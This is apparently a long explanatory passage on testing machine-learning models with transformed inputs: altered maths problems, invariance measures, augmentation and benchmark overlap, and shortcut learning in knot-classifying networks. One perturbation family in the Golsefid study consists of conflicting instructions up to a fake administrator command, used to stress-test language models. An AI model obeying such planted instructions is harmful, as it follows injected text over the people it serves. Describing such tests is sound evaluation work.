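| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

These drops alone cannot show that the models were applying old methods. The PhD students were told to write hard versions that require more advanced skills, so a model with no memory of the originals would probably do worse on them too. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) makes this objection.

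The models' mistakes are better evidence. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random. The chance that they are in consecutive seats is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a chosen order, and the first and third presenters must both sit next to the second. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible orders. The second presenter can be in any of ten seats, and the other two can sit on either side in two ways, so the chance is 20/720, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as "all three are consecutive" and answered 1/12. It got ten of 20 attempts wrong, and about three of those ten contained this mistake.

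Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers and estimated that memorised methods caused 40 per cent of o1-mini's errors and 25 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Even if they read 20 for each model, the estimates are very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 19 to 64 per cent for o1-mini. They found only one case of word-for-word recitation, in which a model gave the same response to the original and the edited problem.

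They also showed each model the original problem and its solution before the edited one. This helped nearly every model on the simple versions. On the hard versions, it helped the large commercial models solve 24 to 40 per cent of the problems they had missed, but it also made them fail many they had solved without it. For most models, the net gain was less than 5 per cent. Some answers would have changed between any two runs, so a comparison with an unrelated worked example would better show how much the old method misled the models.

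All the models in the table are now old, and the source problems are too easy for current ones. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) gives a top score of 96.4 per cent on a set of MATH problems as of January 2026, and the company no longer tests new models on it. Later studies of altered problems give a mixed picture:

- *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) made subtle but crucial changes to simple problems, mostly at elementary school level. Leading models' accuracy often fell by more than 60 per cent. Harder mathematics is a less likely explanation here.
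- *RIDE* (2025) rewrote competition problems to make them harder. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, GPT-5 fell from 93.3 to 86.7 per cent, a difference of two problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 90 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 53.3 to 36.7.
- *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) repeatedly rewrote computer science problems. On those with a known fast method of solution, the average accuracy of 12 models fell from 86.0 to 56.4 per cent once the familiar textbook wording was gone. The rewriting was adversarial, and the second figure comes from only the last version of each problem, so it is not a typical score.

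A better test of whether old methods interfere would compare the edited problems with equally difficult ones that do not resemble familiar problems. If a model did worse on the edited problems, their resemblance to familiar ones would be the likely cause.

### Models that are too stable

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call a classifier *excessively invariant* if its output stays the same when something relevant to the task changes. To look for this, they built an image classifier that could run backwards. It turns each photograph into 1,000 numbers that determine the category, plus a remainder that the classifier ignores. They combined the 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the remainder from another, then ran the network backwards to produce a new image.

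The new images looked like the second photograph, but the network gave them exactly the same probabilities as the first photograph for all 1,000 categories. Every classifier must ignore some information, but this one ignored most of what people would use to name the object. A search produced similar images for an ordinary network. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the standard training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the training labels but does not reward it for using the rest.

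Training a model to be stable can make this worse. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers of handwritten digits. Developers often make such models robust by training them to give the same answer throughout an allowed range of changes. For example, they may allow each pixel's brightness to change by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They assume that no allowed change can turn one digit into another.

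Tramèr and colleagues looked for allowed changes that do exactly that:

1. They took an image of one digit, such as an 8.
2. They searched the dataset for images of other digits, rotating and shifting each one slightly, and picked the closest match, such as a 3.
3. They altered the 8 to look more like the 3 while staying within the allowed range. When the limit was on the number of pixels changed, they grouped the differing pixels and changed only some of the groups.
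4. They showed the results to people, and counted an image as a success if at least 70 per cent of them agreed on the same new digit.

With the 0.4 limit, 37 of 100 automatically generated images succeeded, as did 44 of 50 that one of the researchers made by hand. By contrast, all the participants agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits.

The researchers then tested a classifier mathematically proven to be at least 87 per cent accurate on the standard test images under any change within the 0.4 limit. On the 100 automatically generated images, it gave the original label 96 per cent of the time but agreed with people only 63 per cent. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12 per cent of the time. The proof was correct, but under its definition of accuracy, the original label was the right answer even when the digit had changed.

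This failure follows from making the allowed range too wide. Write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest change that gives image x a different true label, and Δ for a change of that size. If the allowed range extends to some ε larger than ε*(x), training asks for

f(x + Δ) = f(x), although y(x + Δ) ≠ y(x).

If a model is right about x and meets this requirement, it must be wrong about x + Δ. A test that includes a broken variant contains the same mistake.

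A narrower range does not fully solve the problem, because pixel differences are a poor measure of meaning. Shifting a digit slightly can change many pixels but leave the digit the same, while adding a short stroke can change few pixels and turn it into another digit. A range narrow enough to exclude the stroke will also exclude the harmless shift, so the model may remain too sensitive to shifts. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance measure without this flaw is as hard as classifying the images perfectly. They also found that even models trained with limits below 0.1 were worse at noticing real changes than a model with no such training.

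Ordinary test accuracy did not reveal the problem because the standard images are tidy and contain few ambiguous digits. They also contain shortcuts that survive the allowed changes. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit in this dataset is an 8, even when brightness changes by up to 0.4. A model that uses a shortcut can therefore do better on a stability test than one that uses the digit's shape. Adding small rotations and shifts during training made the robust models agree with people more often, but those trained with large limits still did worse than the model with no robustness training.

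A similar trade-off appears in language models that see a group's answers before giving their own. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) measured how well 23 models resisted the group's bad influence and responded to its good influence. Most methods tested improved one but worsened the other. Only having the model reason first improved both, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, on questions whose answers can be worked out. It made no clear difference to either on questions that depend on recalling facts.

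## What a pass or a failure says about other data

A score on a set of variants measures performance on those variants, but most people who run such tests want to know how the model will perform on untested inputs. How well a result generalizes to those inputs depends partly on how precisely the tester has located the failure.

### Finding where the answers start to go wrong

To locate a failure, the tester raises one nuisance factor in steps, keeps everything else fixed, and plots accuracy at each step.

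It is better to plot accuracy against the value of the property being altered than against the amount of change. Take the toy classifier that calls anything wider than 2.5 units a trefoil, and suppose the test rings are spread evenly between 1 and 2 units wide. If the tester enlarges every ring by the same factor, accuracy on the rings is 100 per cent at a factor of 1.25, 67 per cent at 1.5, 25 per cent at 2 and zero at 2.5, which looks like a gradual decline. If the tester plots the same answers against each ring's width after enlargement, they switch from right to wrong at exactly 2.5 units, which reveals the classifier's rule.

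Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, applied stepwise testing to the 100 source problems of GSM-Symbolic, the benchmark whose drops researchers have disputed. A language model rewrote each problem in seven ways, at five levels of severity. Automatic checks admitted 4,473 of the 5,673 rewrites. Six of the seven families of rewrites keep the answer the same:

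- paraphrases
- typing errors and other noise
- changes of layout
- irrelevant sentences
- padding with inessential detail
- added instructions that conflict with the task, from a mild suggestion to a fake command from an administrator

Golsefid measures the magnitude of a change as

1 − 2M/T,

where M is the number of matching characters in the two texts and T is their combined length. For the first five families, this measurement determines the level, so a rewrite requested at level 3 counts as level 2 if it turns out milder. The wording of the added instructions determines the level in the sixth.

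A model's *collapse point* in a family is the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80 per cent of its accuracy on the source items. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with larger changes weighted more heavily, and the collapse point, if any, in brackets.

| Family | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source items | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
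| Paraphrases | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 (level 2) |
| Layout | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 (level 1) | 72.9 |
| Padding | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 (level 3) | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 (level 5) | 74.0 (level 5) | 69.2 (level 2) | 56.1 (level 4) |

GPT-4o mini had trouble with extra text but coped with typing errors, while the much smaller Phi-4-mini showed the opposite pattern. An average over the families would hide this difference. The two strongest models collapsed only under the most forceful conflicting instructions, and it is debatable whether a model should always ignore those. A drop there may show that the model follows the wrong part of the prompt rather than that it can't do the arithmetic.

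Levels cannot be compared between families because each family has its own scale, so level 3 of padding cannot be treated as equal in severity to level 3 of noise. Phi-4-mini did better on padded problems than on the source items. One possible reason is that the checks admitted more rewrites of some problems than of others, so the two scores may come from different mixtures of problems. Using the same source items at every level avoids this.

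The seventh family makes the problem unanswerable, and the correct response is to say so. Its five levels are different kinds of unanswerable question, not degrees of a single change. Three of the models recognised the impossible premises at level 5 only 7 to 8 per cent of the time. In Golsefid's plot of all seven families together, o4-mini's accuracy falls from 98 per cent on the source items to 65 per cent at level 5. Much of that fall comes from the impossible premises, so the combined curve does not show how models respond to stronger property-preserving transformations.

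### Crossing two factors

Changing one factor at a time cannot show whether two factors do more damage together. Suppose a model scores 95 per cent on the source items, 92 per cent with typing errors, 90 per cent with padding and 70 per cent with both. Separately, the two changes cost 3 and 5 points. Together they cost 25, which is 17 more than the sum. This excess is the *interaction*:

a₁ + a₂ − a₀ − a₁₂,

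where a₀ is accuracy on the source items, a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies with one change each, and a₁₂ is the accuracy with both.

A small interaction can be an artefact of the percentage scale, because one point means more near 100 per cent than near 50, so repeating the calculation with log-odds is a useful check. If the two effects added up on that scale, the model in the example would score about 84 per cent with both changes. It scored 70, so the interaction appears on both scales.

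Interactions are also harder to measure than drops. If the four accuracies were independent and equally precise, estimating an interaction would take twice as many source items as estimating a drop with the same standard error. Testing every combination is rarely feasible, since six factors with five levels each, plus the option of leaving each factor alone, give 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations. A more practical plan is to pick one fairly strong level for each factor, test the six single changes and the 15 pairs, and add intermediate levels only for pairs that interact. The combined variants need their own audit, because a paraphrase and a few typing errors can each be harmless but together make a question unreadable.

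### Does stability predict accuracy on shifted data?

Two studies from 2022 asked whether models that are stable under simple transformations are also more accurate on data from other sources.

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, proposed a measure called *effective invariance*. Write p for the model's confidence in its answer to a source item and pₜ for its confidence in its answer to a variant. Then

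EI = √(p × pₜ) if the two answers match, and 0 if they differ.

A model that gives the same answer with confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6. The average over all the items needs no labels.

The study covered 150 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The transformations were quarter and half turns and the removal of colour. The shifted test sets included sketches, artworks, and photographs that an earlier classifier had misclassified. On the main test sets, the correlation between effective invariance and accuracy (converted to log-odds) was above 0.91 for rotation and above 0.84 for colour. On the hardest sets it was at least 0.88, although the rank correlation fell as low as 0.70. Among 90 classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the correlation for rotation was above 0.90.

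Including confidence was important. A common alternative, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the model's full list of probabilities changes. Ideally, it would have a strong negative correlation with accuracy. The correlation was −0.86 on ordinary test photographs, but between −0.30 and 0.13 on three shifted sets. An unsure model spreads its probabilities over many categories both times, so its outputs look similar even if its answers differ.

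Ng, Hulkund and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance*, used only the answers. If a model's most common answer to k versions of an item appears M times, the *neighbourhood invariance* for that item is

M/k.

The same ratio gives a lower limit on a model's error rate, as shown earlier, but here the aim is to predict accuracy from it. Ng and colleagues used each test item and ten variants, so k was 11. They evaluated 4,644 models on more than 100 pairs of training and test sources. The tasks were classifying images, predicting the star ratings of product reviews, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

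The table shows how well neighbourhood invariance ranked models by accuracy on each kind of data, measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one no better than chance. A value of 0.72 means the measure puts about 86 per cent of pairs of models in the right order. For comparison, the last column gives τ for the better of two versions of a method that estimates accuracy from the model's confidence.

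| Test data | Models | Neighbourhood invariance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted versions of ImageNet | ImageNet classifiers | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Photographs selected to fool a classifier | ImageNet classifiers | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Reviews of other kinds of product | RoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Reviews of medicines | RoBERTa | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Sentence pairs from other genres | RoBERTa | 0.73 | 0.57 |
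| Sentence pairs based on clinical notes | RoBERTa | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Sentence pairs based on clinical notes | Small networks trained from scratch | 0.08 | −0.11 |

Stability under simple changes was therefore a good guide to which model would do better on moderately different data. It was much less useful for the clinical notes, and for the small networks it was hardly better than chance.

Predicting a model's accuracy is harder than ranking models. Ng and colleagues predicted it by fitting a straight line to the true scores of other models, which requires labels. The predictions were off by about 12 percentage points on average for the shifted versions of ImageNet and by 31 points for the photographs selected to fool a classifier.

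They also used an artificial task to show how the measure breaks down. They trained 200 small networks to tell whether points lay inside or outside a sphere in 16 dimensions, using only points near its north pole. Close to the pole, the more stable networks were more accurate. The correlation between stability and accuracy fell to about zero an eighth of the way around the sphere and became negative beyond that. Far from its training data, a network may give the same answer for every point, which makes it perfectly stable but no more accurate than chance.

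Poorly chosen transformations also make the measure unreliable. For pictures of digits, invariance to flipping and cropping had a τ of −0.32, presumably because a flipped or cropped digit is often unreadable. Ng and colleagues suggest checking how much a transformation increases the uncertainty of the model's outputs. In their tests, the transformations that failed were those that increased uncertainty the most. This check needs no labels, but it relies on the model under test, so it cannot replace an independent checker.

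Both studies compared models that differed greatly in quality. Models pretrained on more data tended to be both more stable and more accurate, so the correlations do not show that making a given model more stable would make it more accurate. Deng and colleagues found a hint that it might not when they looked at 14 versions of one network trained with heavy augmentation. These versions followed the general trend on ordinary photographs and artworks but departed from it on the photographs selected to fool a classifier. Neither study tested models that write free text, so it is unclear how well the correlations would hold for a chatbot.

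Later papers have built on this work more than they have retested it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites neighbourhood invariance as a measure that still works on shifted data where others fail. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) also ranks classifiers on unlabelled shifted data, but uses only their predictions on the original images. *Unsupervised Source-Free Ranking of Biomedical Segmentation Models Under Distribution Shift* (2025) ranks models that outline structures in medical images, and notes that a model's rank depends on the dataset as well as the model. A tester should therefore measure stability on the data of interest, which is often possible because the measurement needs no labels.

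### Stability weakens far from the training data

A model that learned to ignore rotation from many rotated photographs may not ignore it in other kinds of image. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues tested this on 410 image classifiers in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022). A model is *equivariant* if its output changes in step with its input. For a classifier that should ignore rotation, this means that its output does not change when the image is rotated.

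Their measure is based on the Lie derivative, which is the rate at which the output starts to change as the image starts to move. For a classifier with K outputs, the error is

the average over images of ‖(d/dt) f(Tₜ(x))‖² / K, taken at t = 0,

where Tₜ shifts or rotates the image by an amount t. A perfectly stable classifier scores zero. As in the other studies, models with a lower error tended to be more accurate on ordinary test images. But they were less stable on test images than on training images, and less stable still on medical images of tissue and retinas. The gap was similar for convolutional networks, whose design is supposed to handle shifts, and for transformers, which have no such design.

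*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) found the same thing on a smaller scale. Its networks were trained on either handwritten digits or pictures of clothing, each rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. A network's outputs varied more across rotations when the pictures were of the kind it had not been trained on.

Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022) report a slightly more positive result in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*. They trained networks on rotated digits and tested them on other images. The networks' internal features were still much more stable under rotation than an untrained network's, so some of the learned stability had carried over. But at the final output, the untrained network was the most stable of all, because it barely responded to its input. A tester who sees stable outputs on data far from training should therefore run a sensitivity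 test before counting them as a pass.

### Equal scores, different failures

One model's result may also not hold for another model trained in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if, as with their predictors of eye pressure, it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They also trained image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. The classifiers had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied more on some kinds of corrupted photograph. According to *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), researchers have since used similar stress tests in medical imaging, language inference and clinical prediction.

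Suppose ten separately trained copies of a model all score about 90 per cent on held-out data, but between 60 and 80 per cent on variants. A tester who tries the best copy will report a drop of 10 points, and one who tries the worst will report 30. Each result is correct for the copy tested but doesn't describe the training method, and testing the same copy on more variants would not help. To support a claim about the method, the tester has to train several copies and report the spread. A single copy is enough for a claim about one deployed model, but the test has to be repeated whenever the developer retrains it.

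Accuracy on variants can help a tester choose among the ten copies, but the copy that is most accurate on blurred images may not be the most accurate on images from a new hospital's scanner.

### What happens once the transformations are public

After a set of transformations becomes a popular benchmark, developers start to train on similar ones. Many researchers leave the benchmark's exact transformations out of training to keep the test fair. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this is not enough. They tested small-image classifiers on motion blur, one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C. None had trained on motion blur, but those trained on shifted and otherwise distorted images did much better than a model trained on clean ones. The training images included shifted copies laid over one another,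 which looks a lot like blur. Training on colour changes did not help.

To measure this similarity, they represented each transformation t by its average effect on a neural network's internal features:

f(t) = average over images x of [h(t(x)) − h(x)],

where h(x) is the list of features for image x. The *minimal sample distance* between a training scheme and a corruption is then

min over a in A of ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖,

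where A is a large sample of the transformations used in training, and f̄(c) is the average of f over random examples of the corruption. In other words, it is the distance from the corruption to the closest thing that the model saw in training.

They used the closest transformation instead of the average one because a few similar training examples are enough to keep the error low. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and a kind of speckled noise, the error on speckled images stayed low until almost none of the training images were speckled.

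Mintun and colleagues then trained a classifier with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine basic transformations. A model usually did better on a corruption when its training included a similar transformation. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, but not for brightness.

If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and chose the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, adjusting their strength so that a model with standard training had about the same error rate on both sets. They settled on the selection method before looking at any results for the augmented models. The table shows the error rates in per cent.

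| Training | ImageNet-C | New corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, and AugMix, which mixes many simple transformations, each lower the error on ImageNet-C by about 9 points. On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian's gain almost disappears, while AugMix keeps more than half of its gain. Five other models that do not rely mainly on augmentation show no consistent increase in error, so the new corruptions are not simply harder.

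Training on similar transformations therefore produced some general robustness when the transformations were varied, and very little when they were narrow. A good score on ImageNet-C could not show which had happened. Scores on the new set also depend on which corruptions it includes. Without two of its ten corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have had error rates of 57.3 and 57.2 per cent, against 57.4 for standard training.

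A transformation can still be a useful measure of stability for models trained on it. Ng and colleagues found that invariance to flipping and cropping predicted accuracy almost as well among classifiers trained with those transformations as among classifiers trained without them. But each ranking included only models trained with the same augmentation. The measure is more likely to mislead when only one of the models being compared was trained on the test's transformations.

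### Holding back whole families

Mintun and colleagues compare the transformations used in training to a training set, and those used in testing to a test set. Both sets are tiny. ImageNet-C has 15 kinds of corruption, and several augmentation methods combine only about ten basic transformations. With so few examples, developers can easily fit the test by accident, so Mintun and colleagues argue for a held-out set of transformations unlike those developers use to tune their models.

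Generating fresh variants with a new random seed does not achieve this, because paraphrase is still not new to a model trained on a thousand paraphrases of word problems. Developers of language models rarely publish their training data in full, and the GSM-Symbolic templates have been public since 2024. A high score on new problems from those templates is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a model trained in 2026 than for one trained before the templates came out.

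The tester has to decide which transformations belong to the same family, and a similarity measure can help but may be wrong. One of Mintun and colleagues' ten new corruptions scatters dark pixels over the image, much like the speckled noise in ImageNet-C. Their measure rated the two as far apart, but every augmentation method they tested did better on the new corruption than standard training did.

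Holding back families of transformations has drawbacks. Perhaps only a few kinds of change are sure to preserve the target property, and keeping the best ones secret leaves developers with less to work with. Outsiders also cannot check a secret transformation for broken variants, so an independent auditor should estimate its break rate. Finally, a held-back family can be used only for a limited time, because developers learn something from every score they see.

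Someone who controls the training can avoid some of these problems by leaving out one family at a time. With six families, they would train six models, each on five families, and test each model on the family left out of its training. The average of the six scores estimates how well the training method works on an unfamiliar kind of change, at least if that change is no stranger than the six. If the model will only be used on data with one known kind of change, such as the blur from a particular camera, it makes sense to train and test on that change and claim nothing about other kinds.

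## A complete example: do neural networks recognise knots?

In 2023, Sleiman and colleagues trained small neural networks to name the knot in a simulated loop of string. Their best networks were right 99.9 per cent of the time when choosing among the five simplest knots, and 95 per cent of the time when choosing among 250. One network distinguished the Conway knot from the Kinoshita–Terasaka knot, although the two have the same Alexander and Jones polynomials. The researchers suggested that their networks "may numerically encode a new type of geometric topological invariant".

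Other groups made similar claims. Braghetto, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational autoencoders understand knot topology*, reported 99.8 per cent accuracy on the same five knots. Their network compresses each curve into 32 numbers before classifying the knot, and these numbers were similar for related knots. The group took this as a sign that the network had grasped topological concepts.

In 2026, Mihajlovic and Michieletto tested these claims. Michieletto had also co-written the 2023 paper. The target property was whether a closed curve in space is an unknot or a trefoil. They used only these two knots because a shortcut that works in the simplest case could also work among more complicated knots.

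### Why simulated knots look alike

The earlier researchers generated their curves with molecular dynamics, simulating the motion of a loop of beads joined by springs. The beads repelled one another, which stopped the strands from crossing, and random kicks imitated heat. In the main dataset of Sleiman and colleagues, the chain also resisted bending. It had 100 beads and tended to keep its direction over about ten of them, so it had little room for tight coils.

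They saved a snapshot every 100,000 steps. The size of the loop became unrelated to its earlier size after about 14,000 steps, so the snapshots were close to independent. But independent samples can still come from a narrow range of shapes. A physical chain rarely takes a shape that needs a lot of energy, so a simulated unknot almost never coils as much as an unknot can.

Coiling matters because it affects a curve's *writhe*. Seen from any one direction, a curve appears to cross itself at certain points, and each crossing counts as +1 or −1 depending on which way the upper strand passes over the lower one. The writhe is the average of the sum of these counts over all viewing directions. Coiling an unknotted loop like a telephone cord changes its writhe without knotting it, so writhe is not a knot invariant. But the simulated unknots had writhes close to zero, while the trefoils' writhes clustered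 around a different value.

Many of the networks received a *writhe matrix*, which has an entry for each pair of segments i and j in the curve:

Ωᵢⱼ = (tᵢ × tⱼ) · (rᵢ − rⱼ) / (4π|rᵢ − rⱼ|³),

where rᵢ is the position of segment i and tᵢ its direction. Adding up all the entries gives the total writhe, and addition is about the easiest thing for a network to learn.

In the 2023 paper, accuracy fell significantly on freely jointed chains, whose segments can point in any direction. This was a warning sign, but Sleiman and colleagues mentioned it only as an exception to otherwise robust results.

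### How GEOKNOT makes its curves

Mihajlovic and Michieletto wrote a program, GEOKNOT, to produce a much wider range of shapes. It starts with a knot that runs along the edges of a grid of cubes and changes the knot with two kinds of move.

BFACF moves, named after their inventors' initials, push a small piece of string across one square of the grid. The program picks an edge of the curve and a square next to it. It then removes the square's edges that are already in the curve and adds the others. If the curve would then touch itself, the program rejects the move. *Flat histograms everywhere*, an online tutorial with code, cites a 1991 proof by Buks van Rensburg that these moves can turn a grid knot into any other grid knot of the same type, but never into one of a different type. This guarantee is as strong as the one for Reidemeister moves.

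Each move changes only one square, so reaching a completely different shape takes a very long time. GEOKNOT also uses pivot moves, which swing a long stretch of the curve around an axis. These are much faster, but they can pass the curve through itself and change the knot.

The pivot moves therefore need a checker. GEOKNOT calculates the Alexander polynomial and two Vassiliev invariants, and undoes the changes if the results are wrong for the knot. According to Mihajlovic and Michieletto, no two of the roughly 250 knots with up to ten crossings share all three invariants. They also simplified a small random sample of curves in another program and identified the knots by eye, but they do not give the sample size, so this check does not give an upper limit on the break rate.

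### Sampling rare shapes as often as common ones

Random moves alone would produce mostly typical shapes. GEOKNOT corrects this with a form of flat-histogram sampling based on the Wang–Landau algorithm. In *Implementation of the Wang Landau Algorithm to Cubic Lattice Knots*, Zhu (2019) compares the algorithm to exploring a strange city with a notebook. The walker records every visit to each place and often refuses turns that lead somewhere familiar.

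To spread a sample evenly over writhe, the basic version works like this:

1. Divide the range of writhe into bins and give each bin a score, G, of zero.
2. Propose a random move and find the new curve's bin. Accept the move with probability min(1, e^(G(old bin) − G(new bin))).
3. Add a fixed amount, f, to the score of the bin that the curve is now in, and count the visit. If the program rejected the move, this is the old bin again.
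4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every bin has had a similar number of visits. Then halve f, reset the visit counts and continue.
5. Stop when f is very small, and use the final scores to generate the sample.

The tutorial starts with f = 1. It halves f whenever the least visited bin has more than 90 per cent as many visits as the most visited one, and stops when f falls below 0.01.

Each bin's score gradually approaches the logarithm of how common the bin is, apart from a constant. Suppose curves with a writhe near 0 are 1,000 times as common as curves with a writhe near 6. Their scores will eventually differ by about ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. The program will then accept every proposed move from the common bin to the rare one, but only one in 1,000 in the other direction, which cancels the difference in how common they are.

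As it runs, GEOKNOT's version keeps adjusting how heavily it weights each part of the range, and it saves a curve when that curve falls in an empty part. It can spread the curves over several features at once, including writhe, overall size, the average number of visible crossings, and how often distant parts of the string come close together. Using several features is slower because there are many more combinations to cover.

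If the unknots and the trefoils are both spread evenly over the same range of writhe, writhe gives no information about which knot a curve contains, and a network that relies only on writhe will do no better than guessing. But the user decides which features to spread evenly and over what range, so a score on GEOKNOT does not estimate accuracy on any natural population of strings.

### The networks' scores

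Mihajlovic and Michieletto made three datasets, each with about 1,000 unknots and 1,000 trefoils of 100 points. Two came from molecular dynamics, one at the temperature used in the earlier studies and one at ten times that temperature, and the third came from GEOKNOT. They trained a simple network on each dataset and tested it on held-out curves from the same dataset. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three kinds of input, where chance is 50 per cent. The last column is for networks that received only a few geometric measurements, such as size and total writhe.

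| Dataset | Coordinates | Writhe matrix | Geometric measurements only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, usual temperature | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Simulation, high temperature | 99.9 | 96.7 | 83.1 |
| GEOKNOT | 49.9 | 67.2 | 62.3 |

Networks trained on simulated curves classified GEOKNOT curves correctly about 50 per cent of the time when given coordinates and about 70 per cent when given writhe matrices. The two possible answers were the same as before, so the coordinate networks had dropped from almost perfect accuracy to chance.

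Three published models scored at least 96 per cent on both sets of simulated curves, but they too did badly on GEOKNOT. The model by Sleiman and colleagues scored 52.3 per cent, the one by Braghetto and colleagues scored 31.6, and one by Zhang, Zhu and Dai scored 14.4.

These three scores are hard to compare with the others because the models had more answers to choose from. The first two could choose from five knots and the third from eight, so picking at random would score 20 or 12.5 per cent, although a model that called every curve a trefoil would score 50 per cent. A fairer comparison would use only the probabilities each model gave to the unknot and the trefoil.

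### Looking for shortcuts in the data

To find out which features could serve as shortcuts, Mihajlovic and Michieletto calculated the *mutual information* between each feature X and the knot type Y:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x)p(y))],

where the sum runs over all combinations of feature value and knot type. (For a continuous feature such as writhe, they estimated it from the distances between neighbouring data points.) Mutual information measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the knot. It is zero if the two are unrelated. For two equally common knots, the maximum is ln 2, or about 0.693, which means that the feature identifies the knot every time.

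| Feature | Simulation, usual temperature | Simulation, high temperature | GEOKNOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total writhe | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Sum of the distances between all pairs of points | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Largest distance between two points | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Total curvature | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

At the usual temperature, total writhe reaches the maximum to two decimal places, so that one number is enough to identify almost every knot in the dataset. A tester can run this probe before training any network to find out whether a dataset is suitable.

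The GEOKNOT values are small but not quite negligible. With two equally common knots and a mutual information of 0.03, a rule can still be right up to about 62 per cent of the time. The network that received only geometric measurements scored 62.3 per cent on GEOKNOT. With about 300 test curves, this is clearly better than guessing, so some usable shortcuts must remain in the data.

Mihajlovic and Michieletto also defined a *shortcut index*,

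τ = mₐ / m,

where mₐ is the accuracy of a network trained only on the suspicious features and m is the accuracy of the same kind of network trained on the full input. For the simulated curves at the usual temperature, τ was 1.00. At the high temperature it was 0.83 for coordinates and 0.86 for writhe matrices.

The index τ overstates the importance of shortcuts, because even useless features would be 50 per cent accurate, giving a τ of at least 0.5. Subtracting chance from both accuracies corrects this. For coordinates at the high temperature, this gives (83.1 − 50)/(99.9 − 50) = 0.66, so the features can account for about two-thirds of the network's advantage over guessing. Mihajlovic and Michieletto agree that the features do not fully explain the high-temperature results.

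### Could a network use writhe, or does it?

A τ of 1 shows that the features are enough to produce the score, but a network might reach the same score in another way, as with the pictures of stars and moons. Mihajlovic and Michieletto make this point about their probe, though elsewhere they say the networks are using the shortcuts.

They also measured which inputs most influenced a network's answer, and total writhe had by far the most influence at the usual temperature. But this network received only the geometric measurements, so it had to use some of them. The result therefore does not show what a network does with coordinates.

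Some evidence suggests that the networks used more than total writhe. The unknot and the figure-eight knot both have an average writhe of zero. When Sleiman and colleagues smoothed the writhe pattern until only the total was left, their network confused these two knots. Its near-perfect score on the five knots must therefore have depended on finer details of the pattern. Those details could still be shortcuts, since how writhe is distributed along a curve also changes when the curve is deformed.

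The GEOKNOT scores also suggest that the writhe-matrix network trained on simulations uses more than total writhe. It scored about 70 per cent on those curves, whereas a rule based on total writhe alone could be right on at most about 62 per cent. This is only a hint, because both the mutual information and the score are approximate.

Beda, Mihajlovic and colleagues (2026), in *Writhe-Based Polymer Link Classification Using Machine Learning*, tried removing the obvious features. They studied links, here pairs of closed loops that may be hooked together. A network trained on writhe matrices recognised six types of link with 97 per cent accuracy. They then adjusted the matrices to set the total writhe of each loop to zero, along with the linking number, which measures how many times one loop winds around the other. A network trained on the adjusted matrices still scored about 94 per cent. The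 test set had only 150 links, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

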